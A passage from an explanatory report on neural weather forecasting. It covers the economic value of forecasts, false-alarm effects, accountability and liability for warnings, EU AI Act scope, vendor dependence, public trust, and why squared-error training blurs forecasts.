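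### One forecast, different values

Richardson also gives a score for how much a forecast is worth to a particular user, called relative economic value:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{none}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{none}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Each E is an average expense. Without a forecast, a user who knows how often the event happens either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper, and this gives $E_{\text{none}}$. With a perfect forecast, they protect only when the event is coming. A value of 1 means the forecast is as good as a perfect one, and 0 means it saves nothing. If the value is negative, the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

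Take again the invented town with 40 days of heavy rain in 400. The office's original forecasts had 30 hits and 20 false alarms, and its more cautious ones 36 and 54. Suppose three businesses there each lose £200,000 on a wet day without protection, but pay different amounts to protect themselves. Their total expenses over the 400 days would be:

| Cost of protection per day | C/L | No forecast | Original forecasts | Cautious forecasts | Value of original | Value of cautious |
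|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | 0.02 | £1.6m | £2.2m | £1.16m | −0.42 | 0.31 |
| £20,000 | 0.10 | £8m | £3m | £2.6m | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| £80,000 | 0.40 | £8m | £6m | £8m | 0.42 | 0 |

The original forecasts have the better critical success index, but only the third business should prefer them. The first business would do better to ignore them and protect itself every day. That would cost £1.6 million, while the ten misses alone would cost £2 million.

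Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day for the winter of 2001–02. The single forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble was more valuable to every user and helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose the probability at which to act.

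An average score can hide these differences. The Brier skill score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, equals the overall value to users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For rain above 20 mm a day, ECMWF's ensemble scored only 0.06, yet its value was about 0.6 for the users it suited best, all of whom had low ratios. Low ratios are probably common. The few estimates Richardson collected include 0.02–0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01–0.12 for choosing how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

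### Tornadoes, floods and closed schools

Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, and failing to shelter can be fatal, so it makes sense to warn at low probabilities and accept that most warnings will be false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, reports that about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms and about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes have a warning.

A single flood warning can't suit both a car owner and a hospital. Someone who only has to move a car uphill should do it at a small probability of flooding, while a hospital should wait for a much larger one before it moves its patients, because the move is expensive and itself dangerous. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, most of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, counted a warning as a hit if the river reached a hazardous level, or if it overflowed or broke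 a levee. That standard is more lenient than the one the US National Weather Service uses for tornado warnings, which it counts as false alarms unless a tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period.

When a school district closes for snow, all its pupils lose a day of teaching and some parents lose a day's work. If the schools stay open and a bus slides off the road, the loss falls on a few children. Most of the people who bear C would not have suffered L, so parents can reasonably disagree about the right threshold even if they all believe the same forecast. The official who decides may also consider blame, which the cost-loss model leaves out.

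### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

The cost-loss rule treats each decision separately, but people remember the last warning. If false alarms lead them to ignore later warnings, a forecaster should account for that harm before issuing a warning at a low probability.

Roulston and Smith (2004) add this cost to the model in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, starting with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth 10 dollars, and the wolf would take three sheep worth 200 dollars each, the cost-loss ratio is 60/600, or 0.1. The boy should then cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could be false, but in the fable the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

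In the simplest version of the model, the fraction of people who obey a warning equals the probability threshold t at which the office issues it, so an office that warns at 30% gets 30% obedience. Protection is assumed to cost almost nothing, and all forecast probabilities are assumed to be equally common. The fraction of all losses that fall on days with a warning is then 1 − t², and warnings prevent a fraction t(1 − t²) of all losses. That fraction is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous days, but too few people obey the warnings.

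At the time, the UK's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, far above what the ordinary rule would suggest for severe weather. Roulston and Smith suggest that intolerance of false alarms might justify this. But they chose their assumed link between the threshold and how often people obey warnings for its simplicity, and they acknowledge that the real one is poorly understood. Their more general version also gives a weaker reason for the high threshold, since raising the threshold cuts the expected cost by less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms.

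Researchers who have studied real behaviour disagree about whether the effect exists. The largest estimates come from tornado casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes up to 2004 and found that those in areas with more false alarms killed and injured more people, other things being equal. Expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

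Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done during recent severe weather, within a month of each event. For every extra percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 2% lower, or 18% lower for a ten-point difference. But a county's actual ratio didn't predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. About 65% of residents rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, though in most areas more than half the warnings were false. False alarms seem unlikely to put people off if they don't notice them. Something else about counties with high ratios may explain part of the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution in interpreting it.

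Lim and colleagues found no such link. They surveyed about 4,000 residents of 12 southeastern US states in 2016 and matched the answers to each county's warning record. On average, people guessed that 39% of tornado warnings were false alarms, while the actual rate in their counties was about 87%. The actual rate did not predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. Still, 44% agreed that a false alarm would make them more critical of later warnings, and the study relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour.

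Experiments can isolate the effect, though with much lower stakes. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants repeatedly decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. They found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance.

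*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,000 UK residents played ten rounds of a game for real money. In each round they received a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would pay for protection from an extreme season that would otherwise wipe them out. One group had accurate forecasts. A second group had a system prone to false alarms, which occurred in 48% of the first nine rounds, against 13% in the accurate group. A third group's system missed extreme seasons just as often. In the tenth round, everyone received an accurate forecast.

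| Forecasts in the first nine rounds | Average bid after a warning | Average bid without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to misses | 349 | 202 |

False alarms cut the average bid after a warning by 25 points, a small effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. Misses made people bid more whether or not they received a warning. The probability in the forecast affected bids more than past false alarms or misses did, so people who had experienced many false alarms still bid more when the stated risk was higher.

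The experiments make a small effect plausible, and the larger estimates from tornado casualties may partly reflect other differences between places. Even if the average effect is small, it can be serious in some cases. Lim and colleagues mention research on the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, where frequent false alarms may have affected whether people responded. In Carnation, a US town where the warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again, she would wait and try to find out whether the danger was real.

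Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that false alarms generally don't reduce people's response as long as they understand the basis for the warning. A forecaster who can't tell the public why a neural model predicted a storm may find a false alarm harder to explain. None of these studies tested warnings based on a neural model, so nobody knows how much this matters.

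### Choosing between a neural and a physics-based model

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a neural ensemble, ArchesWeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based one. They used 50 forecasts from each for every start date in 2021 and simulated users in Europe who always chose the action with the lowest expected cost. The two ensembles had similar standard scores for temperature. When users had to decide whether to protect crops from frost 15 days ahead, the neural model cut costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, but raised them by up to 11% for sensitive crops. A slight change in the crop could reverse the ranking. For heat protection ten days ahead, the neural model cut costs by up to 9% at high temperature thresholds, and it did better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. Costs barely differed for wind farms deciding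 how much power to promise.

Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions because they could find no real ones. Few growers make decisions about frost 15 days ahead. They also checked the models against different reference data, using ERA5 for the neural model and ECMWF's own analysis for the physics-based one. The percentages are therefore poor guides to what a real grower would save. The reversal is still good evidence that the model with the better average score isn't necessarily the safer one to act on. Which model is safer depends on whether its probabilities are right near the user's threshold.

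Developers of neural models now often report relative economic value, and some results strongly favour ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports it for one-day forecasts of unusual weather, roughly the top and bottom tenth of what a place normally gets. The single neural forecast had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89.

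But these curves can make a model look more useful than it is. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) notes that its curve shows the highest value from any threshold tested, not the value a user would get from a threshold fixed in advance. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes a neural system for forecasting extreme rain six hours ahead, also reports this maximum. Suppose a model gives 5% whenever the true chance is 20%. Its curve could look excellent, because the calculation can pick 5% as the warehouse owner's threshold. But the owner, who acts at 10% as the rule recommends, would leave the stock unprotected.

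*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) uses the stricter test, in which each user acts when the forecast probability exceeds their own cost-loss ratio. For rain and wind speed, its neural models provided little or no value to users with ratios below 0.01. A miss costs these users more than a hundred times as much as protection, so they lose the most when a model's low probabilities are slightly too low.

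Neural models could also help these users. An ensemble of 50 can't give a probability between 0 and 2%, so it is a coarse guide for someone who should act at 1%. Richardson found that for an event with a frequency of 1%, users with low ratios could benefit from ensembles of several hundred forecasts. Neural models make ensembles of that size practical, but the extra forecasts would help only if the probabilities were calibrated. Developers can correct a known bias by relabelling the probabilities, for example by changing 5% to 20% if the event follows 20% of the forecasts that give it a 5% chance.

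Finding the bias takes a long record when the event is rare. If a model gives a 2% chance of a flood on 100 separate occasions, there is about a 13% chance of seeing no floods even if the forecasts are right. A record with no floods is therefore consistent with a true chance of 2%, but also with one of 0.5%. After 1,000 such forecasts, a service could expect about 20 floods if the true chance were 2% and about 5 if it were 0.5%, and could tell the two apart.

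## Who answers for a forecast

A weather service may need a thousand forecasts to discover that a model's stated chance of a flood is wrong, but after a deadly flood people expect an explanation within days, and the service that did or didn't issue a warning usually has to give it. Accountability here means that a person or office had the authority to decide, can show the reasons for the decision, and must accept the consequences if the reasons were poor. A model's accuracy is relevant to the reasons, but not to who had the authority or who must accept the consequences.

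### Who may issue a warning

In the United States, federal law makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for weather forecasts and storm warnings. The National Weather Service, part of the Commerce Department, makes the forecasts, and its local offices issue warnings for their own counties. Those offices can't order evacuations, because that power belongs to state and local officials. In some European countries, only the national weather service may issue official warnings, according to a request for information from EUMETNET (2026), the network of European national weather services.

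The floods around Valencia on 29 October 2024 show that a public alert can come many hours after a forecast warning. Spain's weather service issued its highest warning for the area at about half past seven that morning. The regional government, which was responsible for sending alerts to people's phones, sent one after eight in the evening, when many streets were already under water. More than 220 people died in the province. In 2025 a judge opened a criminal investigation of the region's former head of emergencies, in which the delayed alert was a central issue.

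Neural models do not change these powers. An office that issues a warning is responsible for it, whatever guidance its forecasters consulted. But the forecaster on shift is less accountable when the forecast reaches the public almost unedited, as the US blend's forecasts for days 4 to 7 do. If such a forecast goes wrong, the managers who chose the models and decided how much testing was enough have the most to explain.

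Anyone with a graphics processor can now run a published neural model and post the result, with no duty to keep issuing forecasts or to explain past ones. *Adoption of Ethical Principles for Machine Learning in the Meteorological Domain* (Benn-Maksimovic, Schmidt and Mahendran, 2026), a white paper written for an EU project that ECMWF helps to run, warns that forecasts that bypass official channels could confuse the public and weaken the national mandate to issue warnings.

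### What forecasters write down

Each local forecast office in the US publishes an area forecast discussion at least twice a day, in which the forecaster describes the weather pattern, says where the models disagree, and gives a level of confidence. For example, a forecaster might write, "Leaning towards the European ensemble for Thursday's rain, since the GFS has moved the last three fronts through too quickly." Broadcasters and emergency managers read these discussions to learn about uncertainty that a map of rainfall totals leaves out. The discussions are also archived, so a reviewer can see what the forecaster thought before anyone knew the outcome.

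A forecaster can write the same kind of sentence about a neural model as about the GFS, for example that AIFS has handled recent fronts best or that its rain looks too smooth. It is harder to explain why AIFS develops a storm that no other model predicts, because the forecaster can't trace the storm to a cause within the model and check that cause against the observations.

This difficulty matters most a day or more ahead. Warnings for the next hour are based mainly on observations, and US tornado warnings include a line naming their source, such as rotation on radar or a sighting by a spotter. Anyone can check the forecaster's reason for such a warning, whichever model produced the outlook the day before.

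After a major disaster, the National Weather Service may also carry out a service assessment. A team interviews forecasters, emergency managers and members of the public, then publishes its findings and recommendations. The assessment of the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, found that most residents didn't take shelter when they first heard a warning, but looked for confirmation first. So a review may find that the forecast was good and the failure came later. The Met Office runs surveys after severe weather for the same purpose. After a red warning for extreme heat one June, 96% of people in the area knew of the warning, and 97% of those took action.

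### What a reviewer could reconstruct

Suppose an office covers a steep river valley that floods when more than 100 mm of rain falls overnight. At 6 p.m., 5 of the 50 forecasts in its physics-based ensemble exceed 100 mm, but none of the 50 in its neural ensemble do. The forecaster, who has found the neural model better all season, issues no warning. By morning 130 mm has fallen and three people have drowned.

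A reviewer can judge the forecaster without examining the inner workings of either model. The archive holds both ensembles, the observations available at 6 p.m. and the written discussion. The reviewer might conclude that a 10% chance of a deadly flood, from a model with a known record, called for at least a watch. Or the reviewer might accept the forecaster's preference for the neural model, if the office had evidence of its performance in heavy rain as well as on ordinary days. That evidence may be thin. Bröcker and colleagues point out that evaluations so far cover one year or a few years, and they want verification methods that make sense in meteorological terms, to provide accountability for neural forecasts.

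The two models differ more when the reviewer asks why the rain was missing. For the physics-based model, the reviewer compares the analysis with balloon readings and follows the forecast step by step. Perhaps the moist air arrived on time, but the formula for showers produced too much rain over the coast, and drier air reached the valley. Modellers can change that formula and run the forecast again. If the new forecast puts rain in the valley, they have a likely cause to fix, though not proof, since a second error may have cancelled the first.

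Some of this is easier with the neural model. A run takes minutes, so the reviewer can start it from hundreds of slightly different analyses and see whether moister air over the sea would have made it forecast the flood. The reviewer can also search the training data for similar storms. If none of the runs floods the valley and the data contain no storm like it, the model probably couldn't have forecast this one. But the network has no shower formula to inspect, and fixing the problem may require retraining the whole model, which could change its forecasts everywhere else.

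Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues worry about floods in which an automated system fails to trigger an evacuation. They argue that if nobody can tell how the model reached its output, it is hard to say who is to blame. In the valley a person made the decision, so the responsibility is clear enough even if the cause of the model's error isn't. Their concern applies more strongly to a system that turns rainfall forecasts into alerts without a person deciding.

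The opposite case is more awkward for the forecaster. Suppose only the neural ensemble had predicted the flood, and the forecaster had set it aside because no other guidance supported it and nobody could explain why it predicted so much rain. If people then died in the flood, a reviewer would find that the office had ignored a correct forecast. But if the forecaster had issued a warning based on the neural model and the valley had stayed dry, the only defence would have been the model's record. That record is a good reason to rely on the model in general, but it may not satisfy people who were evacuated overnight unnecessarily.

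All of these reconstructions depend on records. *Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) sorts its advice to developers into what they must, should and could do. Developers must keep versions of both the model and its training data, and must publish release notes that describe known changes in behaviour. They should also store training logs and document any dependence on particular hardware, because the same network can give slightly different results on another machine. If an ensemble uses random numbers, a reviewer also needs those numbers to reproduce it exactly.

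### Two cases of blame

Reviews like these take months, and politicians may act sooner. On 20 August 2022 the Hungarian government postponed the national day fireworks in Budapest, about seven hours before they were due to start, because the weather service had forecast storms. A storm had killed five people at the same event in 2006. This time the storms missed the city, and the next day the weather service apologised and explained that a less likely outcome had occurred. On 22 August the technology minister dismissed the head of the service and her deputy without giving a reason. Their colleagues publicly demanded their return and said that forecasters had done their best under considerable pressure from decision-makers.

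Under the cost-loss model, the postponement may well have been right. With a crowd of that size beside the Danube, even a modest probability of dangerous weather would justify acting, and the display was delayed by only a week. The dismissals were based on the outcome, which is a poor guide to whether a forecast was reasonable.

The floods in central Texas on 4 July 2025 killed more than 130 people, many of them at camps along the Guadalupe River. The local National Weather Service office issued a flood watch the afternoon before and a flash flood warning for Kerr County at 1:14 a.m. It issued its most urgent message, a flash flood emergency, soon after 4 a.m. The head of the state's emergency agency said the forecasts had never shown the amount of rain that fell. Critics pointed to vacancies at the office after federal staff cuts, and the Democratic leader in the Senate asked the Commerce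 Department's inspector general to investigate the vacancies. The service replied that it had put extra forecasters on duty that night.

Many independent meteorologists defended the warnings, and attention turned to whether people had received them. The stretch of river had no flood sirens. At a hearing in Kerrville at the end of July, the county's emergency coordinator told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep in the early hours. As at Valencia, much of the failure seems to have come after the forecast, although a forecast of heavier rain might have woken more people.

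Both disputes bear on how willing managers will be to depend on a neural model, though neither was about one. A service head who could lose the job over a single false alarm has a motive to prefer guidance that is easy to defend, even if another model scores better. The physics-based model that everyone else uses is easy to defend, because a forecaster who relies on it and is wrong has made the same error as most of the profession.

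### What the courts have decided

American courts rarely make the government pay for a bad forecast. Since 1946 people have been able to sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but the law exempts decisions that involve discretion. In 1986 a federal appeals court applied this exemption to weather forecasting in *Brown v. United States*.

The case began with a storm that hit lobster boats on Georges Bank, off New England, in November 1980. The winds and waves were far worse than the National Weather Service had forecast. The government hadn't repaired a faulty wind sensor on a weather buoy in the area. Families of fishermen who drowned sued, and in 1984 the trial judge found the government negligent over the buoy and awarded them about $1.25 million. The appeals court reversed the decision. It reasoned that a forecast is an uncertain prediction, and that how much to spend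 on buoys and how reliable to make the service are policy decisions that courts shouldn't second-guess.

A decision to adopt a neural model, or to retire a physics-based one, looks like the kind of discretionary choice that US law exempts from negligence suits. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that officials have no discretion where a rule specifies exactly what they must do. A family could therefore sue over its claim that the government had licensed a polio vaccine without test data that its own rules required. If a weather service's rules required a year of parallel running and its staff skipped it, the exemption might not apply either. A claimant would still face other obstacles, including a bar on claims over misrepresentation.

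Courts have also distinguished making a forecast from passing on a fact. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), an appeals court held the government liable because controllers at New York's main international airport had not told a crew that visibility had dropped before a fatal landing. Private forecasters have their own legal protection. In 1999 a federal court in Florida dismissed a suit against the Weather Channel over a fisherman's death, ruling that a broadcaster does not owe a legal duty to everyone who watches its forecast.

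The position differs elsewhere:

- English courts generally don't hold a public body liable for failing to protect people from harm it didn't cause, unless it took on responsibility for them in particular. A forecast for the whole country would rarely meet that condition. A forecast that an oil platform pays for might, though its contract will probably limit the damages.
- Italian prosecutors can bring criminal charges. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 people. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence. The case was about earthquakes, but forecasters face the same criminal law.
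- The EU's new rules on product liability cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and they count software, including AI, as a product. If a claimant can't prove a defect because the technology is too complex, a court may presume one. The rules don't treat information as a product, so a forecast itself probably falls outside them, while the software that turns it into an automatic shutdown of a plant may fall inside.

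### Whether the EU AI Act covers weather forecasting

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by its intended use. It puts the heaviest duties on developers of high-risk systems, who must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Most high-risk systems fall under an annex that lists uses in eight areas. Weather forecasting isn't on the list, which is exhaustive according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The closest listed uses are safety components of critical infrastructure and systems that dispatch emergency services.

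| What the AI system does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Monitors the weather, identifies flood-prone areas or models the spread of wildfire | Not high-risk |
| Interprets flood or fire risk so that commanders can place crews in advance, with analysts and a commander confirming | A listed use, but exempt as preparatory work |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and triggers the dispatch of crews, or clearly recommends where to send them | High-risk |
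| Links live water levels to the operation of locks | High-risk |
| Predicts sewer overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk |

The lock and sewer examples count only if a member state has identified the operator as critical. The same neural rain forecast could feed every system in the table, so the duties fall on whoever builds the system that acts on the forecast. Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues note that these builders may struggle to assess their own risks without good documentation of the underlying model. A weather service may therefore have to supply records for a law that doesn't directly bind it.

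Under the draft guidelines, a developer can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. The exemption in the second row depends on the system's task, which is to prepare an assessment that people then make. The system in the third row is high-risk even though it supports staff without replacing their decisions.

Some boundaries of the high-risk category are debatable. The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, excludes forecasts of imbalances in the electricity grid on the grounds that they have no direct link to harm, although it notes that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. By that logic, a rain forecast that misleads a flood agency would also fall outside the category, however many people it endangered.

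The rules for high-risk uses on the list don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the law firm Cooley describes in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The guidelines are still a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

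The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, but they don't cover neural weather models either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained only on weather patterns with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the Commission's usual threshold, but the Commission doesn't count the model as general-purpose because it can't generate language and does a narrow set of tasks. For now, the Act requires little of a service that runs a neural weather model, beyond a general provision on staff's knowledge of AI. If the service also offers a chatbot, it must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system.

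### What aviation regulators require

Aviation has much stricter rules about forecasts, which long predate neural models. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, requires each member state to designate an authority for aviation weather. In the UK this is the Civil Aviation Authority, and the Met Office provides the forecasts. EU law, which the UK largely retained after leaving, requires a forecast provider to hold a certificate, run a quality management system and employ competent staff. The provider must also manage changes to its systems under the regulator's oversight and keep the forecasts it issues for at least 30 days, or longer if an investigation needs them.

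Much of the accountability for a forecast concerns results and procedures. For example, international guidance suggests that an airport forecast should get the wind direction right to within 20 degrees in 80% of cases, and a black-box model could meet that target. It is harder to show a regulator that the model will keep meeting it after a change, or in conditions that are rare at the airport.

The Met Office's aviation team has written "Trustworthy AI" principles for its machine-learning products, which Chitson, Fallon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Integrating 'Trustworthy AI' Principles into Machine Learning for Aviation Weather Forecasting*. The team has applied them to detecting storm clouds at UK airfields, automatically checking airport forecasts and forecasting thunderstorms globally. It has also worked with the Civil Aviation Authority on what the industry would need to use machine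 learning safely. Chitson and colleagues report that such products can have fewer false alarms and lower running costs than conventional ones. They list three remaining difficulties: few observations exist for some hazards, conditions shift over a product's lifetime, and AI products face regulatory hurdles to approval.

A shortage of observations is the hardest problem to solve with better documentation. Aircraft, for example, encounter icing in places where there are no instruments on the ground. A provider that seldom measures a hazard can't show that its model is right about it 80% of the time.

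### Models that belong to private companies

Huawei, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft developed many of the best-known neural weather models, and the US National Hurricane Center already consults one of Google DeepMind's. Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues point out that the expense of training such models limits how many organisations can do it, and that some of the companies that do also control search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. They see a potential conflict of interest, and a particular problem for Europe, which would depend on non-European companies.

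A weather service depends less on a company if it has a copy of the trained network. It can then keep running that version after the company stops supporting it, provided the licence allows this. Huawei released Pangu-Weather free of charge, but only for non-commercial use. If the service receives only forecasts over the internet, the company can change the model overnight, raise the price or stop supplying them. In the flooded valley, a reviewer might find that the company had replaced the model a month after the flood and kept no copy of the one that missed the rain.

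No general law obliges a company to keep that copy for a weather service, so the service has to require it in the contract, along with notice of changes and a guaranteed period of supply. The guidelines by Schmidt and colleagues suggest two other things the service could ask for: a register of the supplier's users and the versions they run, so that the supplier can tell them about changes, and a plan for keeping forecasts available when some of the input data are missing. The guidelines are voluntary and are meant for developers of forecasting systems in general.

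EUMETNET's members share these worries. In its September 2026 request to companies, the network asks how services could use private AI without "structural dependency or vendor lock-in", and lists long-term pricing, continuity and national control among its concerns. It also asks how to stop companies from quoting benchmark results selectively or presenting them as an official endorsement. The request is an early, non-binding step. It lists Microsoft's Copilot assistant as an author, so the network already depends on private AI to some extent.

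EUMETNET gives the highest priority to chatbots. It expects many people to ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude whether Saturday or Sunday is better for flying a drone, without opening a weather app. It wants the chatbot companies to keep the official wording, severity level and source of each warning, and to show whether the warning is still current. It also wants users to be able to tell the official warning from the chatbot's own advice. If a chatbot tells a driver that a road is safe while a red warning is in force, the driver may not know to check with the weather service, even though the service has done its job.

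Weather services have long depended on others for satellites, supercomputers and data. Many European services also rely on ECMWF's models, but ECMWF is governed by its member states, so their weather services can formally object to changes. A service that is a technology company's customer has a contract instead, and can fall back on a physics-based model if it has kept one.

### What the public thinks

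The Met Office surveyed more than 6,000 UK adults about AI forecasts and published the results in 2026 in *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. Around 80% would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, for both everyday and important events, compared with around 40% for potential AI forecasts. About 78% rated physics-based forecasts as accurate, compared with 45% for AI forecasts.

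TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* gives higher totals for confidence, 87.7% for established methods and 49.4% for AI, but the gap is about the same size. It also reports that 30% were "very confident" in established methods and 11% in AI.

Part of the gap comes from people's unfamiliarity with AI forecasts. About a fifth of respondents said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1% for physics-based ones, according to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. Among those who gave an opinion, roughly 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate, against 79% for physics-based ones, which narrows the gap from 33 points to about 23. Edward Pope, who led the study, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", since people have had decades of experience with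 physics-based forecasts and almost none with AI ones.

People in the survey were judging forecasts they hadn't seen, and they may act differently when a warning reaches their phone. Their answers still matter to a service considering how to describe its methods, because a warning that people doubt protects fewer of them. The survey also compared one kind of model with the other, whereas the Met Office expects to blend the two and have its meteorologists keep adjusting the details.

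## Where neural weather models go wrong

To adjust a neural forecast well, meteorologists need to know which way it is likely to be wrong. Neural models tend to blur small features, understate some extremes and make tropical cyclones too weak, and the winds and pressures they predict aren't always physically consistent with each other. Developers have largely fixed some of these faults in their newest models, but not all.

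### Why training can reward a blurred forecast

A blurred forecast can have a lower RMSE than one that puts a storm in the wrong place, and training a network on squared error favours blurring in the same way. Suppose a thunderstorm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of four neighbouring valleys, each equally likely given the analysis. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong valley makes two errors, because it predicts rain where none falls and no rain where 40 mm falls. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, since a forecast with no storm makes only the second error.

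| Forecast | Mean squared error if the storm hits valley 1 | If it hits another valley | Average over the four chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm in valley 1, none elsewhere | 0 | 800 | 600 |
| No rain anywhere | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 mm in every valley | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The blurred forecast wins, and this is no accident of the numbers. If $f$ is the forecast for one valley and $Y$ the rain that falls there, with average $\mu$ over all the possible outcomes, then

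$$E[(f - Y)^2] = (f - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(Y).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected error is smallest when $f = \mu$, which here is 10 mm. A network trained to reduce squared error therefore moves towards the average of the possible outcomes. No valley actually gets 10 mm, and an office that warns at 30 mm would not issue a warning based on this forecast. Forecasts also become more blurred further ahead. If the storm could hit any of ten valleys by the next day, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 4 mm in each. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues note in *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) that a storm forecast for the wrong hour incurs the same penalty as one forecast in the wrong place.

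McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues measured the blur by comparing the energy of high-altitude winds in ten-day forecasts with the energy in the analysis, separately for large and small features. All the neural models had too little energy in features smaller than about 2,000 km. The Chinese weather service's model had too little in features up to about 8,000 km, but it also had the lowest RMSE of any neural model beyond day seven. Its developers had tuned it on forecasts out to ten days, so its training favoured averaging the most. The German service's model, trained only on three-hour forecasts, kept the most detail, but its errors grew faster.

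Most physics-based models kept the right amount of energy, although Brazil's model damped too much of it. Hybrid models recovered much of the missing detail, but their temperature RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2°C higher than that of the neural forecasts that steered them. Some of that extra error probably comes from the double penalty, since a forecast that contains storms can put them in the wrong place.

Developers have since found ways to train a neural model without this incentive. One is to have the network produce an ensemble and to score the whole set with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

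$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

Here $y$ is the observed value, and $X$ and $X'$ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. The first term penalises distance from the observed value, the second rewards spread, and a lower score is better. On average, in any one of the four valleys, an ensemble whose forecasts all give 10 mm scores 15, and one whose forecasts all give no rain scores 10. An ensemble in which a quarter of the forecasts give 40 mm and the rest give none scores 7.5. Under this score, the best strategy is to draw sharp storms in different places, and the forecaster can count how many of them hit a given valley.

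Google DeepMind trained its FGN model this way. Its earlier model, GenCast, instead uses diffusion, in which a network learns to turn random noise into realistic weather. Blurring is therefore a fault of models trained to produce a single forecast with the least squared error, not of neural models in general. But the national services in McTaggart-Cowan's comparison were still developing models of that kind in 2026, so forecasters will continue to see blurred forecasts.

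### Radar nowcasting and the forecasters' rankings

Developers of rain nowcasts had the same problem earlier. By 2020, neural networks could locate light rain better than the traditional method of moving radar echoes along their track, but the networks' maps blurred within an hour. In *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (2021), Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues from DeepMind and the Met Office measured this blurring in two such networks. The radar data had a resolution of 1 km, but at 90 minutes ahead one network had an effective resolution of 16 km and the other 32 km.

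The team's own model, DGMR, uses the last 20 minutes of radar images to predict the next 90 minutes in five-minute steps. During training, one network generates radar sequences and two others learn to distinguish them from real ones. The first examines single images and can detect blurred rain, while the second examines whole sequences and can detect rain that moves erratically. Training also penalizes the generator when the average of several nowcasts differs from the radar observations, which keeps the rain in roughly the right place. Each run takes about a second and starts from different random numbers, so a forecaster can produce many versions of the next 90 minutes.

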